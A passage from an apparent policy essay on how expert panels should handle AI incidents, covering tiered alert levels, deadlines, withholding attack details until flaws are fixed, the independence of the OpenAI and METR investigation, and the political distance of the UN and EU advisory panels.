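A qualified alert is binary, like WHO's declaration of an international emergency. Experts may therefore hesitate to send one, as WHO's committee did in January 2020, especially if it could lead to drastic measures. The US Department of Commerce took one such measure in June 2026, when it used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and reversed the 18-day suspension at their own discretion, without any process set out in law.

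Most useful responses to an incident are far less drastic than restricting a model. A first level of alert could require a company to preserve its records and keep a runnable copy of the model, and ask other developers to check for the same weakness. A second level could bring in outside investigators, and only a third would restrict the model. The same scale would work for a sudden jump in capability, where the first step might be to repeat the test in another laboratory before anyone announces a new danger.

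Each level also needs a deadline. The EU could require its panel to meet within three days of a serious incident report and use whatever evidence exists. The panel would often have to say at first that it does not know, but it could identify the records it needs before anyone deletes them.

### Publishing without helping attackers

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version", and promises on the brief's web page to keep earlier versions available as it updates the text. This is a good way to publish fast advice, because readers can see what changed. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which is another reason to keep the old versions.

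Details of an attack can help other attackers, a risk that SAGE's papers on school closures did not pose. A panel could withhold the method until companies have fixed the flaw, but publish at once what happened, who was affected and how confident it is in its findings. It should also say what it has withheld and for how long. Companies will be tempted to cite security to hide embarrassing facts, so an outsider who has seen the full text should confirm that each deletion protects security. METR partly did this in its statement about OpenAI's deletions.

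### Rival investigators and interference with findings

OpenAI and METR wrote separate accounts, and METR did not see OpenAI's before publication. But the accounts were not independent in the way SPI-M-O's teams were, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and commented on its draft. A second outside team with the same transcripts would be a better check, particularly because AI did most of the reading. The two outside teams could use different models to read the transcripts and compare results only at the end.

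METR also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these changes resembled what the White House did to the CDC's guidance, and the authors kept control of their conclusions, but the organisation under investigation still commented on how the findings should sound. In AI, a company may be better placed than any politician to soften an expert's report. Publishing the requested edits, the remedy suggested for the CDC, would work here too.

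Political distance also matters, and the UN panel has plenty of it. Its findings need no approval from governments or the UN, and it offers options instead of recommendations. Oweke warns that experts who are completely isolated from governments may see their work go unused. The Inquirer reported that the United States has already said it "will not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The EU panel, by contrast, works closely with the AI Office, so its questions reach companies, but outsiders cannot easily tell its advice from the regulator's decisions. Publishing the panel's advice separately, as the UK eventually did with SAGE's, would help.

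Finland and Norway have led a proposal, signed by 20 other countries, for an international organisation to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. An open letter supporting the Canadian plan also points out that the AI Act's most demanding rules rely on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That capacity is probably more urgent than a new committee, because the EU already has sixty expert advisers, and in November 2026 they were still waiting for companies to say how many incidents there had been.
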